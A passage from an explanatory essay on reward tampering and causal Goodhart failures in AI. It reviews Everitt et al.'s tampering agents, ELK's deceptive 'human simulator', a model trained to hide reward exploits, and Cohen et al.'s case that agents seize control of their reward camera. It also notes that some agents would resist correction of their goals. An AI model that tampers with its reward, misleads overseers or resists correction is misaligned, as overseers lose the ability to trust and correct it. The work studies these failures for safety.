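with D = 1 and K = −1 at the start. But D and K are themselves stored on squares of the grid, and the agent can flip their signs by standing on them. It gets the most reward by changing K to 1 and filling the goal area with rocks and diamonds alike. This is tampering with the *reward function*, the rule that turns a situation into a reward.

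In another version of the grid, the reward rule is unchanged, but it depends on what the agent's camera shows. The agent can visit a square that adds a fake diamond to the camera's image, as if it had taped a small photograph to the lens. With enough fake diamonds, it can walk to the goal area and collect the reward for diamonds that are not there. This is tampering with the reward function's *inputs*, and the delusion box is an extreme form of it. It needs a different remedy from tampering with the reward function itself.

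### Judging the future by today's reward function

The remedy for tampering with the rule is *current-reward-function optimization*, which Everitt and colleagues trace to a 2007 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary agent judges a plan by the rewards it will receive, and those depend on whatever the reward function has become by then. The modified agent simulates where the plan leads and scores every future situation with the reward function it has now. If Sₖ is the situation at a later step k, and Θₖ is the version of the reward function at that step, then at time t

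an ordinary agent maximises Σ R(Sₖ; Θₖ), and the modified agent maximises Σ R(Sₖ; Θₜ).

Nothing the agent does at time t can change Θₜ, so it gains nothing in the second sum by flipping K. To calculate that sum, the agent must evaluate the reward function on situations it has not visited. This is often practical, because the reward function is usually a computer program.

*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) describes an experiment on a similar grid, where agents could push words around to change the rules. The ordinary agent soon learned to change the rule so that it was rewarded for rocks, which were more plentiful than diamonds. The modified agent left the rule alone. The ordinary agent earned more reward, but the modified agent collected many more diamonds. These were small learning systems, not ideal planners, so the experiment shows that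 the idea can work in practice, at least when the programmers can tell the agent which squares hold the rule.

The remedy has a drawback that depends on how the agent thinks about its own future. If it foresees that a later change to its reward function would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to prevent any such change, including a correction by its users. An agent that ignores this effect will neither resist correction nor help with it. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent of this second kind that can start an unstoppable diamond-making process. Even if it knows that the user wants only a million diamonds and will try to change its reward function after that, it will start the process, because its current reward function counts diamonds.

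### The expert and the fool

In practice, people often train a reward function from feedback, which gives an agent something else to tamper with. Everitt and colleagues give a small numerical example. A user wants either rocks or diamonds. At the first step an expert, who always tells the truth, says "diamonds". The agent can then either try to collect something or ask a fool, who always says "rocks". It always finds a rock when it looks for one, but finds a diamond only a quarter of the time. It gets a reward of 1 for collecting whichever one was named in the latest answer.

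Looking for diamonds twice gives the agent an expected reward of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while asking the fool and then collecting a rock gives it 0 + 1 = 1. An agent that scores both plans by the expert's answer, the only feedback it has when it chooses, gives the second plan a score of 0.

| Plan | Value to an ordinary agent | Value by the expert's answer | Diamonds expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for diamonds twice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
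| Ask the fool, then collect a rock | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary agent can know that the fool says "rocks" to everyone and choose to ask the fool for that reason.

Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that treats answers as evidence about what the user wanted all along. This agent too rejects the second plan, provided the designers have correctly told it how the answers are produced, so that it knows the fool's answer carries no information about what the user wanted. Here causal knowledge does protect the user, because the agent's objective refers to the user's wishes and not to the latest answer.

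### Rewards for what the agent believes

Judging by the current rule does not help when the agent fools its camera. The relationship between the world and a camera image is too complicated for a designer to specify for the agent. Everitt and colleagues address this problem with Hibbard's idea, which they call *model-based rewards* in 2019 and *belief-based rewards* in the revision. The reward function takes the agent's beliefs about the world as input instead of the image. A fake diamond on the lens then earns nothing, as long as the agent knows it is fake.

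This seems to invite the agent to tamper with its beliefs instead. Everitt and colleagues argue that the agents they study would not, because each chooses plans using its current beliefs about the future, not the beliefs it will hold later. If such an agent expects a plan to leave the goal area empty, it will not choose that plan just because the plan would make it believe the area was full. The argument applies to the agent as a whole. If one part searches for plans and another predicts their results, the search can still find plans that the predictor wrongly rates highly. They note that this happens in practice and usually makes the system ineffective.

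The analysis covers agents that maximise the objective in the diagram and describes what they would tend to do as they became more capable. A system that has to learn its goal from rewards might learn a different one, a problem that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne took up in 2022. Everitt and colleagues also leave open how to write a good reward function.

Belief-based rewards also need a reward function that can read the agent's beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues give a small example of how this can go wrong. One version of an agent's world model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), while another might list the possibilities in the opposite order and represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function fitted to the first version would encourage the opposite behaviour after a switch to the second, even though nothing in the world had changed.

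### The pointers problem

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, took up this difficulty in a 2020 essay, *The Pointers Problem*. He argued that what people value depends mostly on *latent variables*, which they infer rather than observe directly. We see light and hear sound, but we care about trees, cars and other people, and about how they really are. Someone might hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily. They may never find out, but they would not be content with a comforting lie.

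But latent variables belong to a person's model of the world, and the model may be wrong. Wentworth gives the example of a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts. An AI system that tries to make the ghosts actually happy will find nothing in the world to act on. "Tree", by contrast, refers to a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and even a mind very different from ours could notice that studying one tree tells it about others. The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, or in another agent's world model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means.

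Asking people what they want does not solve the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds, some with a genocide under way in a little-known country, and asks them to rank the worlds. The person notices the genocide and ranks the world low only if the pictures happen to include news reports of mass graves. The system may conclude that people want massacres to stay out of the news. It could instead ask people to rank its possible actions, but then they would have to predict the results themselves. It would also learn little from people's behaviour about how much they value the happiness of strangers they cannot affect.

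Wentworth called this the main conceptual barrier to aligning AI with human values. Abram Demski, whose posts had given the problem its name, connected it to Goodhart's law in a 2021 sequel, also called *The Pointers Problem*. A system that searches for options that look good to people is not searching for options that are good, even if it has a perfect model of those people.

The problem is less severe for some goals than for others. Diamonds are much easier to identify than happiness, and a system that has learned English may already represent what people mean by "diamond". Someone would still have to make the system pursue diamonds rather than people's reactions to them.

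### The guarded vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, studies this problem using the example of a diamond kept in a high-tech vault. The vault's many locks, sensors and machines are too complicated for its owners to operate, so an AI system operates them. One part of the system, the *predictor*, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

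Some of those actions may replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with the camera, and the footage would still look perfect. But the predictor could not have forecast that footage so accurately without somehow representing what would happen to the diamond, so it contains the information the owners need. Christiano and colleagues called the problem of extracting this information *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. They did not want to rely on extra cameras, because a clever enough plan might make all of them show false footage, and they thought it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect a diamond from the system that guards it.

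The obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, a part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The owners train it on simple cases in which they are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly in hard ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce:

- The *direct translator* looks up what the predictor represents and puts it into human terms. The predictor might record what is at every point in space, for example, and the translator would check whether the diamond's position is inside the vault.
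- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the footage, and says that.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, which includes every training case. If the people supplying the answers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator fits the training data better because it reproduces those mistakes. Their answers differ when a plan is subtle enough to fool a person. The direct translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

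Yudkowsky had made a similar point using labelled pictures of smiles, which several different rules could fit. The vault example adds a definition of failure that excludes a lack of knowledge or capability. Christiano and colleagues count a case as a failure only if the system understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" then considered repairs to the training and possible ways to defeat each one. In one repair, a person secretly operates the vault, tries to fool a second person who is observing, and supplies the correct answers afterwards. Suppose a human could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera, but the observer checks only a few and misses the one the operator exploits. A reporter that imitates the observer will answer wrongly and be penalized. But a reporter that imitates a more careful human, one who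 checks all hundred, will get every training case right and still miss an attack that relies on physics unknown to people.

The next repair is for AI assistants to teach people the missing physics. This may fail because training a network to predict something can be much easier than explaining it. A network might predict how proteins fold, for example, long before anyone could say why they fold that way. A third repair replaces the human world model with the best one a computer can find, but that model may contain nothing recognisable as a diamond. This is the pointers problem, which Christiano and colleagues had reached by another route. They then looked for ways to make training favour the direct translator even where both reporters give the same answers, and argued that the ones they tried were not enough either.

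They were deliberately looking for the worst case, and rejected a strategy if they could think of any plausible situation, however unlikely, in which it would fail. They did not claim that training would usually produce the human simulator, and wrote that it was not obvious which reporter would result. They hoped for significant progress within a year.

### Where the problem stands in 2025 and 2026

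Nobody has found a general solution. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the reason. It models the problem using causal influence diagrams, with a separate node for the evaluator who marks the system's answers. In the paper's terms, a system is *honest* if it always gives the answer it considers most probable, and an *evaluation simulator* if it gives the answer the evaluator considers most probable. In the paper's example, the system judges whether computer code is correct, and the evaluator is an engineer who can miss subtle bugs.

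They prove two results about systems that perform as well as possible. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every such system is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances, the outcome depends on the training method, and a method that doesn't favor any of the equally capable systems may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

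The second result rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it does not establish how likely a system is to be honest. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and they might favour honest ones. The proof also does not rule out methods that examine a system's internals instead of marking only its answers, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback. They set the pointers problem aside by assuming that people and the system divide the world into the same variables, and they say that without this assumption it may be hard even to define an honest answer.

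They also point to two lines of research from 2025. Adam Karvonen and colleagues train language models to explain what is going on inside other networks. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would be honest by design and have no goals of its own. Friedl and colleagues note that their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI.

Other researchers have tried to train language models to give answers that match what they have learned. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a model during training how good its evaluator is, from weak to strong. People using the model then tell it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. No ideal evaluator ever grades its answers, so the method depends on the model extrapolating correctly from weaker evaluators.

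*Split Personality Training* (2026) gives a model a second, honest persona that comments on its behaviour. The researchers tested it on a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit invented flaws in a reward system. An outside observer could not have recognised these exploits, but the honest persona detected them with 96% accuracy. It also often listed them when the researchers asked it to talk about itself, which they had never trained it to do. They acknowledge that the persona relies partly on shortcuts learned from its training examples, but the results are still good evidence that a model can hold knowledge it conceals in its ordinary answers, and that training can bring some of it out. The researchers could run this test because they already knew what the model was hiding, whereas the owners of the vault would not know.

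It may also take less work to elicit beliefs from capable models than from weak ones. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred what a model believed about a case from many of its responses, then asked it directly for a probability. In the best models, that one answer gave over 90% of the predictive power of the full inference. In weak models it was a much poorer guide. This counts against the idea that capable models routinely say one thing and act on another. But the comparison is between different outputs of the same model, so a system whose answers and choices both followed what a human would believe, rather than its own beliefs, could produce the same result.

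## 2017 to now: the case that the failure is a mistake about causes

Ring and Orseau's agents used the delusion box because they understood it. People who act on the wrong variable, by contrast, usually want the right thing but are mistaken about what causes it, and they change course when they find out. In December 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named this mistake "causal Goodhart" and saw little reason to worry about it in AI.

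### Four ways a measure can fail

Garrabrant identified four ways a measure can stop tracking a goal once somebody uses it to choose or act. In 2018, Manheim and Garrabrant gave each a simple formal model. Garrabrant's readers found that the link between height and basketball skill illustrates all four.

| Kind | What breaks the link | In basketball |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high measure also chooses whatever else raises it, such as luck | The tallest player is rarely the best, and one recent "most valuable player" stood 6 ft 3 in |
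| Extremal | The link holds for ordinary values but not for extreme ones | Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 8 ft 11 in, needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | Someone raises the measure by a route that does not raise the goal | A team puts its players in high heels |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the choice of measure | A college player tells his team's press officer to list him at seven feet |

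Regressional failures are unavoidable but mild. If the measure is the goal plus random noise, M = G + noise, then picking the highest M also favors high noise. When goal and noise vary equally and both follow a bell curve, a player who measures 10 points above average will typically be only 5 points above average on the goal. Picking the highest score is still the best policy. Extremal failures are worse because the relationship between the measure and the goal changes at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limits.

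Causal failures require an intervention, which can happen at several points in the causal graph. A teacher who drills general test-taking skill acts on a shared cause of two test scores, and each score is then weaker evidence about the other. A robot that covers its dirt sensor acts on a link between the floor and the reading. A teacher who rewrites the grades changes the measure directly. Adversarial failures involve a second party, as in the possibly untrue story that the British in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

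Garrabrant's test for the causal kind of failure is whether it disappears when someone looks for cases where the measure is already high instead of making it high. For example, a coach who recruits tall people gets better players on average, but a coach who gives players high heels does not.

He had trouble finding realistic examples. One was a person who avoids doctors because healthy people seldom hear bad news from them, but he could think of no good example in AI. He wrote that most AI systems did not act in settings where the problem could arise. Where they did, he called such errors "easily avoided", because designers could use statistics to infer the causal structure and check that the measure causes the goal before acting on it. A commenter suggested an AI example, Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea that an AI system should maximise complexity. Humans cause most of the complexity in the world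 today, but they would not in a world that a machine had made as complex as possible.

### Ignorance as the only cause

Justin Shovelain and Mateusz Bagiński, researchers at the group Convergence Analysis, made a much more general claim in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* (2025). They argue that every Goodhart problem comes from misunderstanding how actions, goals and measures affect one another. They write that an agent that maximises expected utility can run into one only through ignorance or a lack of computing power.

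Their argument uses a causal graph with three variables. I is the intervention, which the agent sets. T is the target, which it cares about. M is the measure, which tells it about the target:

I → T → M.

Each variable X in such a graph takes the value

X = f(parents of X, Uₓ),

where the parents are the variables with arrows into X, and Uₓ is a random term that stands for everything left to chance. An agent that knows the arrows, the functions and the distributions of the random terms can calculate, for every setting i open to it,

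V(i) = the expected value of u(T) when the agent sets I = i,

where u scores how good each value of the target is. It then picks the setting with the highest V(i). Suppose that some action would raise M without raising T. The agent's graph contains the extra arrow from I to M, so a rise in M by that route does not count in the action's favour. The agent can still have bad luck, but no other choice would have been better given what it could know in advance.

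When such an agent goes wrong, it must have misjudged the arrows, the functions or the random terms, or run out of time to do the calculation. Alzheimer's research may illustrate a mistake about arrows. Researchers developed drugs to attack amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits in patients' brains, but the plaques may be only a symptom. Parents who kept small children away from allergens had a relevant variable but the wrong function. The immune system needs exposure to learn which foods are safe, so avoidance made allergies more likely. Planners who underestimate how often very severe accidents happen have the random terms wrong. If chance only adds to the target or subtracts from it, however, misjudging it makes the forecast wrong but does not change which action is best.

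An agent can make these mistakes because it learned something false, because the world changed after it learned, or because its own action changed the relationships it relied on. Manheim and Garrabrant had used a case of the last kind to argue that causal Goodhart requires no misunderstanding. In their example, a regulator uses a wind-speed model to decide where to build windmills, and builds so many that they alter the wind. The model may have been perfectly accurate for a landscape without windmills. But a regulator who had also modelled the windmills' effect would have planned differently, so Shovelain and Bagiński can fairly call this ignorance too.

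The agent in this argument learns only by watching and then acts, a simplification that leaves out experiments. Experiments are probably the best evidence for the argument, because they can expose mistakes that nobody suspected.

### The heart trial

From the 1970s, doctors in Europe and the United States tried to prevent sudden deaths among people who had survived a heart attack. Extra heartbeats were a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. According to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, nobody had verified that these drugs reduced the risk of sudden death.

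The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in June 1987 at 27 clinical centres, tested the practice. According to Veeva's record of the trial, doctors first gave patients a drug openly to find those who responded to it. They then randomly assigned those patients to a drug (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) or a placebo, without anyone knowing who was getting which. The researchers therefore already knew that a drug could suppress these patients' extra beats, and the trial tested whether suppressing them would save lives.

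The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial stopped using encainide and flecainide in April 1989 because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* gives the causes of death.

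| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disordered heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

Most of the extra deaths came from disordered heart rhythms, which the treatment was meant to prevent. The researchers could not explain why. They kept testing moricizine until August 1991, when they stopped that part of the trial early too, again because of excess deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should no longer follow treatment strategies designed solely to suppress these extra beats.

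This supports the capability view. The doctors knew a great deal about the heart and were still wrong about what suppressing the extra beats would do. Watching more untreated patients would not have corrected them, because extra beats were associated with sudden death in those patients. They discovered the mistake by intervening, and they could stop prescribing the drugs without knowing how the drugs killed people. An agent can apparently fix a causal mistake without a complete causal model if it acts on the measure and then checks the effect on the goal.

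The researchers had to count deaths, the outcome they wanted to reduce, because the drugs would have looked like a success if they had counted extra heartbeats instead. About 37 more patients died on the two drugs during the experiment than would have died at the placebo rate. The experiment tested heart-attack survivors, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors then extended the finding to patients with quite different heart conditions, without direct data to support this. An experiment can establish whether a lever works in the circumstances it covers, but a robust lever has to work in many others.

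### The dog and the barometer

Reinforcement learners experiment constantly, by acting and seeing what happens, but Ashton's experiment with a simulated dog suggests that whether they learn to tell causes from mere signs depends on how they use the results. DQN learned to force the barometer to "high", while A2C learned to wait for a genuine high reading.

Ashton's settings make it possible to calculate what the mistake costs. High and low pressure are equally likely, the barometer is right 90% of the time, and the weather that follows matches the pressure 90% of the time. A genuine high reading therefore means sunshine with probability

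0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82,

and going out without a coat earns 0.82 × 8 − 0.18 × 8 = 5.12 points on average. A forced high reading carries no information about the weather. Sunshine and rain are then equally likely, so going out without a coat earns nothing on average, and the dog has already lost a point by staying in to press the button. If it had put on its coat at the low reading and left at once, it would have earned 1.84. Since half of all first readings are low, the button-pressing strategy should average (5.12 − 1)/2 = 2.06 points, which is almost exactly what DQN scored.

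DQN learns *off-policy*, estimating the value of the best strategy from experience it may have gathered while following other strategies. A2C is *on-policy* and learns only from experience gathered with its current strategy. Ashton suggested that this protects A2C, because the current strategy carries information about whether a high reading is likely to be genuine. He was surprised that A2C did so well, since it had no direct record of its button presses either.

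In a second experiment, Ashton raised the chance of the pressure staying the same from one step to the next to 75%, which made the current weather a second clue. A2C found the best strategy in all ten runs and averaged 3.58 points. DQN averaged 0.87 and still pressed the button in every run, although in two of them it had learned not to press it when the reading was high and the weather was sunny.

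The failure has an identifiable cause and a plausible remedy, as the capability view would predict. Ashton wrote that letting the learner see its earlier actions and observations might solve the problem. But he doubted that this would always be enough, because real problems contain hidden variables whose effects may outlast any record the learner keeps. He tested small networks with default settings and did not try networks with a memory.

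He also pointed to a possible example in work by David Ha and Schmidhuber, who had built a system that learned an internal model of the video game Doom. The system sometimes found strategies that worked in the model but failed in the game. It loses points from such an error whenever it plays the real game, so further experience there can correct the error.

### Manheim's doubts

David Manheim thought that Garrabrant had made causal errors sound too easy to avoid. In 2018 he argued that making AI more capable would not remove them. He considered regressional and extremal failures manageable, because designers could limit how hard a system pursues a fixed measure and check its results before it moves into unfamiliar conditions. A mistaken causal model is harder to guard against, because a cautious system uses the same model to decide which actions are cautious.

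One of Manheim's reasons was that inferring causal structure takes a great deal of data and is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every large case quickly. He wrote that even randomised trials do not settle the structure unless they test every combination of factors. Ten factors that can each be on or off make 1,024 combinations, and thirty make more than a billion.

He also worried that a plan based on a slightly wrong model can have terrible effects, which may become obvious only after a long delay. An intervention can also change the causal structure it was based on. Birds eat crops, so a government that wants more grain may decide to kill them, as China's did. But the birds also eat insects that attack the crops. The connection between birds and lost grain holds while there are birds to keep the insects down, and killing the birds removes that condition.

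Manheim did not expect tests to reveal such mistakes. In a test, people usually use their own understanding of causes to choose which actions a system can take. Simple test worlds also lack the complex relationships that lead to these mistakes. He therefore expected the mistakes to appear when systems were fully deployed. Designing a system to have as little impact as possible would not help much, because it would estimate its impact with the same faulty model. People who approved its predicted results in advance would not foresee the real ones either.

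One reader replied that existing research already addressed the problem implicitly, because it aimed for a system that understands the risk of causal Goodhart and acts conservatively when the risk is high. The reader added that any good theory of decision-making should recommend this. Manheim answered that the system would still have to identify causes correctly while interfering as little as possible, and he didn't think anyone was working on that. Someone responded that it was a major goal of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work on decision theory. When asked in what sense discovering causes was NP-hard, Manheim cited a paper on decisions under causal uncertainty and acknowledged that computational complexity was not his field.

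The computational argument is weaker than it sounds, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and people routinely find good but imperfect solutions to NP-hard problems. The argument also applies to humans, who act successfully on many causes they only partly understand. An AI system that constantly failed at causal inference would probably not be capable enough to be very dangerous. Manheim's points about delay and changing structures are harder to answer. A system could be right about thousands of causes, become powerful as a result, and still be wrong about one whose effects take twenty years to appear.

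Abram Demski and Garrabrant made a related claim in 2019, that the four kinds of failure tend to appear in order as optimisation power increases, first regressional, then causal, extremal and adversarial. Optimisation power here means roughly how effectively a process searches for high values of the measure. They offered this order as a rough rule. It makes some sense, because causal failures require an agent that can change things, and a weak agent may only be able to choose among existing options.

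On this account, a system can have causal failures only once it reaches a certain level of power, so they are not simply a weakness that systems outgrow. But they need not keep getting worse, because a system with the power to change things often also has the power to see what its changes did. Demski and Garrabrant's example was carrying an umbrella to make it rain, an error that a few dry days would correct. They warned, though, that an agent has little guarantee of learning to choose its actions well unless the true world is among the possibilities it considers.

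### When the designer makes the mistake

Another reader later asked Manheim whether causal Goodhart could happen only if the AI system understood the world less well than people do. He answered partly no, giving the example of someone who asks for a glass of water. The system knows that water can be ordinary or heavy, and decides to supply equal amounts of each. This would be disastrous, but the harm might not show for months. The system may have the better causal model here, and the person made the mistake by not specifying what kind of water to bring.

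Designers can make a similar mistake with a reward model that scores longer answers higher because good answers tend to be long. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi study several causal structures, including one with a hidden common cause. They find that training on such a structure without accounting for it separates the proxy from the goal.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how much harm an imperfect reward model does in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used these comparisons to train smaller reward models. They then selected or trained a language model's answers to score well on the smaller models. As they pushed harder, the gold score first rose and then fell. When they generated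 many answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, the whole improvement has disappeared.

Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, generally led to higher gold scores. A language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the reward model no more than one with 1.2 billion. Both findings fit the capability view, since better knowledge on the designers' part helped and a more capable system did no extra damage. But the researchers compared only two sizes of language model, and they thought both were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that their curves might not hold for systems that could do so. They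 also attributed most of the eventual fall in gold scores to extremal Goodhart, not causal Goodhart.

Their gold model was also correct by definition, whereas human raters can be wrong. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Reward Hacking* that more data will not solve the problem if raters favour long or flattering answers. A larger set of ratings would contain the same bias and might make the reward hacking worse. They therefore tried to build causal knowledge into the reward model.

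Researchers have done this in two ways, according to *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026). Some weaken the effect of irrelevant features on the reward, and others strengthen the effect of relevant ones. Wang and colleagues chose to weaken the irrelevant ones. Ideally, the reward r should satisfy

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)),

where T(z) is the question and answer as they would have been if the irrelevant feature, such as length, had the value z. Checking this directly would require pairs of answers that differ only in length, which are very hard to produce. Wang and colleagues instead sort answers into groups by length and penalise the reward model if the pattern of rewards differs between groups. This is a weaker condition, because a reward model could meet it and still respond to length in individual cases.

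To test the method on flattery, the researchers altered their training data so that the phrase "Yes, you are right." was much more likely to open the preferred answer than the rejected one. They then trained chatbots with different reward models and generated 50 answers to each test question. With an ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 answers to 92.67% of the questions. A penalty applied to all the training answers together reduced that share to 62.64%, and applying it separately to preferred and rejected answers reduced it to 19.78%.

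The penalty can remove useful information too. Wang and colleagues also trained systems to judge whether reviews were positive, using data in which praise was correlated with a particular topic. For restaurant reviews that mentioned price, the separate penalty nearly eliminated the bias and raised accuracy from 71% to 99%. For film reviews that mentioned music, it reduced the bias but lowered accuracy from 74% to 56%.

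This method works only on features that designers think to name. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that designers can't easily anticipate everything a system might exploit. Their reward model, CausalRM, is designed to identify irrelevant features without being told what they are. It divides its internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the reward from only one. A second network tries to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training adjusts the division to make that prediction fail.

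CausalRM's rewards hardly varied with answer length. When Yang and colleagues planted a stock opening phrase in the training data, CausalRM's accuracy at predicting preferences fell by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary reward model. They also used each reward model to train language models to solve mathematics problems, then checked the answers.

| Reward model used in training | Problems answered correctly |
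|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 66.9% |
| Ordinary | 67.8% |
| InfoRM | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 74.0% |

InfoRM, an earlier design, also tries to filter out information irrelevant to people's preferences. The language model trained with it ended up much worse than before, while the reward InfoRM predicted drifted far from the model's real performance. Designers can evidently be badly wrong when they believe they have removed the irrelevant features.

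CausalRM did much better, but its results do not prove that it separates causes from mere correlates in general. In the test with the planted phrase, the phrase helped predict which answers people preferred, and nothing in the ratings marked it as irrelevant. The way CausalRM divided the two was useful in these experiments, but Yang and colleagues do not show that it must be useful elsewhere.

Both methods also try to capture what causes people to prefer an answer, which is not always what makes it good. Wang and colleagues use "true" causality to mean what the user believes to be true. If a confident tone persuades raters, confidence is a real cause of their ratings, and an accurate causal model of those ratings would reward it even in wrong answers. Designers would have to know they did not want this before they could correct it.

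### Whose ignorance it is

Shovelain and Bagiński define a Goodhart failure from the agent's point of view. The target does not change as the agent expected, and on learning this, the agent sees that it should have acted differently. This definition covers the doctors who prescribed flecainide, but not a chatbot that pads its answers for reward, knowing that padding does not improve them. Like the agent in the clinic that wants a high score, the chatbot gets what it wants, and learning more about the quality of its answers would give it no reason to stop.

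The claim that all Goodhart problems come from ignorance therefore depends largely on the definition. If an agent would act the same way after learning all the facts, its behaviour does not count as a Goodhart failure, however bad the result is for somebody else. The claim is right for an agent pursuing its own goal, and it is a good reason to expect capable systems to stop making mistakes like the dog's.

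The claim also applies to the chatbot's designers, whose intervention is the choice of reward and whose target is good answers. If they had known every way to earn the reward, and which of them the chatbot would use, they would have chosen a different reward or not trained the system at all. So somebody was ignorant, as Shovelain and Bagiński say. But making the chatbot more capable adds to the chatbot's knowledge, and the designers learn from this only if it tells them what it knows or they find out in some other way. Until then, a more capable chatbot may find more unforeseen ways to earn the reward. Shovelain and Bagiński leave this problem for later work, which they say includes the question of how to get an AI system to aim robustly for the right thing.

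## 2022 to now: whether experiments reveal the intended goal or the reward signal

The doctors who tested flecainide counted deaths because they wanted to prevent deaths, but a reinforcement learner that runs an experiment measures its reward. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argued that a capable agent will therefore learn from its experiments how to get the reward signal, whatever the signal was meant to represent. Ring and Orseau had given their agents a delusion box built for self-deception, but Cohen and colleagues argued that an agent could deceive itself with an ordinary camera.

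### The box and the camera

Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. The box is never wrong, so the measure is sound. The designers point a camera at the box, a program reads the digits in the picture, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent must learn which actions raise the number.

Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, explained the argument step by step in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The interviewers asked why the designers could not simply tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen answered that an agent needs a program for choosing actions, and that he had seen no convincing way to turn a sentence into one, though he did not think it impossible. Otherwise some physical device has to carry the information:

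state of the world → number on the box → number the camera sees → reward.

The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. On the *box hypothesis*, its reward is the number on the box. On the *camera hypothesis*, its reward is the number the camera sees. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, these numbers are equal and both hypotheses predict every reward equally well. By Bayes' rule,

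P(camera | data) / P(box | data) = P(camera) / P(box),

so a million ordinary observations leave the agent's relative confidence in the two hypotheses where it started.

An experiment can distinguish the box hypothesis from the camera hypothesis. In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter imagine the agent putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the paper shows 1, the box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the camera hypothesis predicts 1. The agent gets 1, so it rejects the box hypothesis. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the same test with a photograph of a smiling person glued over the camera, which recalls Hibbard's smiles.

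No experiment of this kind could have favored the box over the camera. The agent can change what the camera records without changing the box, but a change to the box affects the reward only if the camera records it. The agent might still reject the camera hypothesis in favor of one even closer to itself, such as the signal in the wire behind the camera. Its tests can only move its beliefs in that direction, away from the state of the world.

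One suggestion is that the designers cover the camera themselves during training and press a button to mark those rewards as false. Cohen replied that the camera hypothesis would then become "what the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button", which again fits all the evidence. But each such trick complicates the camera hypothesis but not the box hypothesis. Enough of these tricks might stop the agent from considering the camera hypothesis at all, and Cohen said he would like people to investigate this.

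### Six assumptions

The argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so understands what information is worth.
3. It does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the box hypothesis.
4. Experiments cost it little.
5. Its range of actions is wide enough that some plan would give it lasting control of its reward.
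6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents whenever winning is possible.

The first four are enough for the agent to run the test and act on the result. The last two concern what happens after it has learned to tamper, when it would compete with people for resources.

Cohen supports the first with an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it must spend its first few attempts at each game working out what earns points. He thinks many valuable jobs are like this.

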